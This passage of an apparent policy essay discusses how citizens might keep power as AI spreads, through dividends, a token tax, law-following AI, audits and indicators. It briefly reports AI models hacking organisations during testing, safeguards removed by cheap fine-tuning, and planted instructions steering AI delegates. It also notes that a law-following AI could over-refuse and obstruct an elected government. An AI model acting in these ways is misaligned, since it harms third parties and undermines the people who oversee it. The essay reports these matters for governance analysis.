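People whose work nobody needs might keep some influence by owning part of what replaces them, as in Davidson's suggestion that governments give everyone capital. The closest thing to a trial is in Alaska, which since 1982 has paid nearly every resident a yearly dividend from a fund built on oil revenue. The state constitution protects the fund's capital but not the dividend. In 2016, when the state was short of money after oil prices fell, Governor Bill Walker vetoed about half of that year's payment, and the state's supreme court upheld the veto. His successor, Mike Dunleavy, campaigned on restoring the full amount, but legislators have kept paying less than the old formula would give.

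Shares in each person's name would be harder to cut, because courts protect private property. But people can sell shares. When Russia gave its citizens vouchers for stakes in state companies in 1992, many sold theirs cheaply and a few buyers built up large holdings. A ban on selling could prevent this, but a later parliament could lift it. Broad ownership therefore depends on courts and on the votes of many owners.

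Taxes on AI use would replace some of the revenue that governments now get from wages. Irwin and colleagues propose a "token tax", named after the fragments of text that language models read and write. AI companies already charge many customers by the token, and the tax would add a percentage to the bill. Only final users would pay, so a chatbot that one business sold to another would be exempt. The money would go to the country where people used the AI, making it harder for a company to avoid the tax by moving its profits abroad.

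A company could still under-report its tokens, so Irwin and colleagues want the cloud provider that runs the model to check. The provider would first test the reported count from outside. If that failed, it would charge a standard amount based on average use, and as a last resort it would inspect the system's internal workings. A company that both makes the model and owns the cloud would have to check its own tax bill. Irwin and colleagues acknowledge other objections, including that the tax could discourage innovation and that countries with powerful AI companies could block it. They call for more research and report no trial.

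Even a token tax that worked perfectly would give citizens little leverage. Suppose a government pays a woman 1,000 dollars a month and collects 50 dollars in tax on the AI services she buys. She can threaten to withhold only 50 dollars from a government that can withhold 1,000 from her. Irwin and colleagues want the tax passed while governments still have reasons to look after citizens, so it would have to depend on voters who still have leverage for other reasons.

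### Keeping armed force answerable to law

A government could limit how far it automates its police and army, so that it always needs many people's consent to use force. In November 2022, San Francisco's elected supervisors voted to let police use remote-controlled robots to kill in extreme cases. They reversed the decision after a week of protests. The supervisors had to face voters again, and the police did not yet depend on the robots. Armies are harder to restrain. A US Defense Department directive from 2012, revised in 2023, told commanders to keep "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, but the department could rewrite it without asking Congress. A country that limits its own army also has to worry about rivals that don't limit theirs.

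Another approach is to build AI that refuses unlawful orders, as the KGB officers refused to storm the Russian parliament in 1991. In *Law-Following AI* (2025), Cullen O'Keefe and three co-authors propose that AI agents, especially those working for governments, should refuse to break certain basic laws even when their users tell them to. Since 1956, German law has similarly forbidden soldiers to obey orders that would involve committing a crime.

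AI systems do not yet follow the law reliably. AP's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026) reports that Anthropic's models hacked into three organisations during testing. The disclosure came days after OpenAI said its own models had hacked another company. Whoever controls a system may also be able to retrain it. In 2023 Xiangyu Qi and colleagues removed many of GPT-3.5 Turbo's safeguards by training it on ten harmful examples, for less than 20 cents. Newer systems may resist this better, but a defence ministry with full access to its own model could spend far more on retraining it.

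Someone also has to decide which orders are unlawful. In Poland, where the government and the Constitutional Tribunal each denied the other's authority, a law-following system would have had to take a side. A system that refused too readily could also obstruct an elected government, much as the ministry did in the invented republic. The safeguard would be stronger if parliament paid only for systems that an independent body had tested, and if changing their instructions required approval from people who answered to different institutions. Parliament would have to set those conditions while the army still needed parliament's money and the cooperation of human officers.

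### Keeping delegation revocable

Expiry dates force a government to ask for a power again, but they are useful only if the people who want to keep the power need votes they might not get. In 2015 the law that the US National Security Agency used to collect Americans' phone records in bulk was about to lapse, two years after Edward Snowden revealed the programme. The agency's supporters could not get enough votes to renew the law unchanged, and Congress replaced it with one that ended the bulk collection. In contrast, national emergencies declared by a US president expire after a year unless the president renews them, which requires only a notice. Presidents have renewed the 1979 emergency over Iran for more than four decades.

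Parliament must also be able to let the power lapse. If only one AI system can pay the country's pensions, members will renew its contract on almost any terms. Since January 2025, European Union law has required banks to have tested plans for leaving the suppliers of their most important technology, and financial supervisors enforce this. Governments could demand the same of their own agencies. Ireland's health service suddenly had to work without its computers in May 2021, when a ransomware attack made it shut them down. Hospitals cancelled many appointments but kept running on paper, and recovery took about four months.

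The main objection is cost. In the earlier example of the overloaded claims official, the agency would need more than twelve times as many staff to do the same work without AI, and no finance ministry would pay the extra staff to wait for an emergency. A cheaper option would be to keep a second supplier ready and have staff process a small sample of claims by hand every month.

Parliaments also need staff who can check a minister's claim that something is impossible. The US Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment in 1972, and the office wrote about 750 studies on subjects from missile defence to health care. A new majority stopped funding it in 1995 to save roughly 20 million dollars a year. The office had helped members question the executive, but it had no powerful supporters, and few voters knew it existed.

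### Strengthening citizens

Kulveit and colleagues propose AI delegates that would argue for people's interests and keep up with faster AI systems. Gudiño-Rosero (2026) tested a first step towards this in *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy*, using data from Brazil's 2022 presidential election. Volunteers chose between pairs of policies drawn at random from 67 in the programmes of Lula and Bolsonaro. Six language models, trained on some of these choices, then predicted the others. They were generally more accurate than a rule that assumed people on the left always preferred Lula's policies and people on the right Bolsonaro's. The models also improved estimates of what the participants as a whole wanted when only a sample of their answers was available.

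The models in that test are now old, so current ones might predict better. But even a delegate that was right nine times in ten would misrepresent its owner on 20 of 200 proposals, and she would have to read them all to find out which. Gudiño-Rosero also studied how attackers could plant instructions in the text that such systems read, to amplify some opinions or suppress others. And a government can ignore a million accurate delegates as easily as it can ignore an opinion poll, unless the delegates help people organise or the law gives their votes some effect.

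Citizens' assemblies, which have a longer record, bring together people chosen by lot to hear evidence and make recommendations. Ireland's assembly of 99 citizens recommended ending the country's constitutional ban on abortion. Only a referendum could change the constitution, so voters made the final decision, and in 2018 about 66 per cent of them agreed. France's climate convention of 150 members relied only on President Emmanuel Macron's promise to pass on its proposals "without filter", and he rejected some while his government weakened many others.

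Bachmann and colleagues want the public to share in decisions at every stage of building an AI system, including whether to build it, which data it learns from and what goals its developers set. They offer a mathematical framework for combining people's preferences but do not test any particular institution, and the framework includes nothing that would make a company accept the result.

### Who can enforce the rules of 2026?

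Some outside checks on AI companies already exist. Under the White House accord of 29 September 2026, six companies promised to monitor their models, have an internal team and an external auditor test the monitoring, and put an independent committee of the board in charge. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* reports that the accord is not legally enforceable, although Donald Trump called it "morally binding". According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, the companies choose their own auditors, and the accord provides for neither a government-appointed auditor nor a single method of testing.

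Illinois's SB 315, which became law in July, requires yearly outside audits. According to National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance*, the heaviest duties fall on companies with more than 500 million dollars in revenue that train the largest models. California's SB 813 sets up state-approved organisations to verify AI systems, but companies don't have to use them. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* says that if someone sues over harm from a model, a company's audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. This gives companies that fear lawsuits a reason to volunteer for audits.

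The European Commission has the broadest powers. Since 2 August its AI Office has been able to demand documents from providers of general-purpose models, evaluate the models and order changes, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026).

| Instrument | Who can enforce it | Strongest measure | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
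| White House accord | Nobody, under the accord itself | Public criticism | Companies are to hire auditors by 31 December and have minimum standards by 31 January 2027 (CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026)) |
| Illinois SB 315 | The state attorney general alone | Penalties of up to 1 million dollars, then 3 million | In law, but a ban on false statements starts in January 2027 and audits in January 2028 |
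| California SB 813 | Courts, if someone sues; a state agency supervises the verifiers | Damages, which an audit might reduce | In law, with criteria for verifiers due by 1 May 2027 |
| EU powers over general-purpose AI | The European Commission | Fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher, or loss of access to the EU market | In use since August, with formal requests for information |

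For a company with 50 billion dollars in yearly revenue, the largest Illinois penalty would be 0.006 per cent of that revenue, while the largest European fine would be 3 per cent, or 1.5 billion dollars. The Commission can threaten a fine that large because the companies want European customers. It has started cautiously, with requests for information. It sent the first on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, or on 29 August, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. By late November it was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, Uuk (2026) reported in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*.

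Other governments can put pressure on the Commission in turn. Soares (2026) reports in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* that Trump warned the EU would pay "a very big price" when the Commission fined Google 890 million euros under a different law. Soares also quotes Chloé Touzet of the campaign group SaferAI, who expected the first three to six months of enforcement to set the tone for years.

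Auditors are a weaker check when the companies they examine also pay them. Rif Saurous of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with AI companies (CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*). An expert panel advising Governor Gavin Newsom recommended in November that California consider assigning auditors itself. The panel also wants mandatory testing and for the state to have the power to order emergency shutdowns, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). The legislature would have to pass these proposals.

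Jeremy Kudon, who represents AI start-ups, objected that compulsory audits are too expensive for small firms, though Illinois's $500 million threshold exempts most of them. Jon Iwry, a researcher at the University of Pennsylvania, thought the requirements were modest for such powerful technology (Shaw Local's *Bill regulating powerful AI models advances* (2026)).

State laws also last only as long as Congress allows. The FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in July, would have barred states from imposing new audit, risk disclosure and incident reporting duties on AI developers. One of its sponsors, Lori Trahan, announced on 19 November that she would rewrite it so that stronger state laws survived (Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026)). A lawsuit may be enough to weaken a law. Colorado replaced its AI act with a milder one in May, before any court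 had ruled on challenges from Elon Musk's xAI and the Justice Department, according to Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026).

All four instruments regulate companies, and none would stop a government from using AI to ignore its own voters. Some rules in the EU's AI Act come closer by requiring human oversight of AI that authorities use in areas such as benefits, policing and the courts. The EU has postponed these rules until December 2027, and the act exempts military and national security uses.

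### How could people notice a loss early?

The website *Tracking AI Influence* collects measures of AI's role in the economy, culture and society. Use of AI can grow without people losing control, so measures of what citizens and officials can still do would be more informative.

One indicator is the share of government revenue that comes from taxing people's work. Taxes on individuals still provide most US federal revenue, and income taxes and social security contributions provide about half of tax revenue in the average OECD country. A steady fall in this share would suggest that governments were becoming less dependent on workers. But income tax also covers investment income, so the figure could stay high while wages shrank. It also doesn't measure how far the police have been automated.

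Agencies could also publish how often human reviewers overturn automated decisions. From 2014, Polish job centres used a program to sort unemployed people into three groups, which determined the help they could get. Clerks could change the result but did so in only about 0.6 per cent of cases, according to figures publicised by the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital rights group. Such a low rate may mean that clerks were rubber-stamping the results, but it could also mean that the program made few mistakes. Reviewers who overturn one decision in 100 could be catching every mistake, if the system makes one per 100 decisions, or missing 19 of them, if it makes 20.

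Planting known errors among the real cases would distinguish the two offices. Airports already test screeners this way by adding images of weapons to scans of passengers' bags. The test would still miss errors nobody thought to plant, including a policy that the system applied consistently but the elected government never chose.

The time needed to reverse a policy is easier to measure after the event. Hungary's new government removed a hostile president about two months after taking office, while Chile took fifteen years to abolish Pinochet's appointed senators. Australia's government took more than two years to give up Robodebt after tribunal members began rejecting the debts it raised. The measured time should run until people are treated differently, because an agency may carry on as before after parliament repeals the law. This indicator covers only policies that somebody tried to reverse.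 Faster reversal is also not always better, because a government that can undo anything in a week can also undo protections for its opponents.

The most direct sign that votes are binding is that policy changes when the government does. Robert Thomson and colleagues (2017) examined more than 20,000 election pledges from 57 campaigns in 12 countries and found that parties that entered government were significantly more likely to have their pledges fulfilled than parties that did not. Researchers could track that gap over time. If 70 per cent of governing parties' pledges and 30 per cent of other parties' pledges became policy, the gap would be 40 points, and a fall to five would be alarming. Researchers should calculate the gap separately for subjects such as defence and banking, because many kept promises on schools could hide a complete failure elsewhere.

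The United States will soon provide a test involving AI itself. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won both houses of Congress that month, and that more than half of voters in an NBC exit poll said AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice. Trahan announced her rewrite of the FRONTIER Act sixteen days after the election. But if Trump vetoed a stricter bill, overriding him would take 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, and the Democrats have about 259 and 56. If the bill failed for that reason, it would not show that votes had lost their force, because Americans also elected the president.

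Counting pledges would also miss promises that parties no longer make. In the invented republic, politicians might eventually learn which policies the lenders and generals would block, and stop proposing them. The winners would keep most of their promises, and the gap between winners and losers could look healthy even though voters no longer had a say on taxes or the military alliance.
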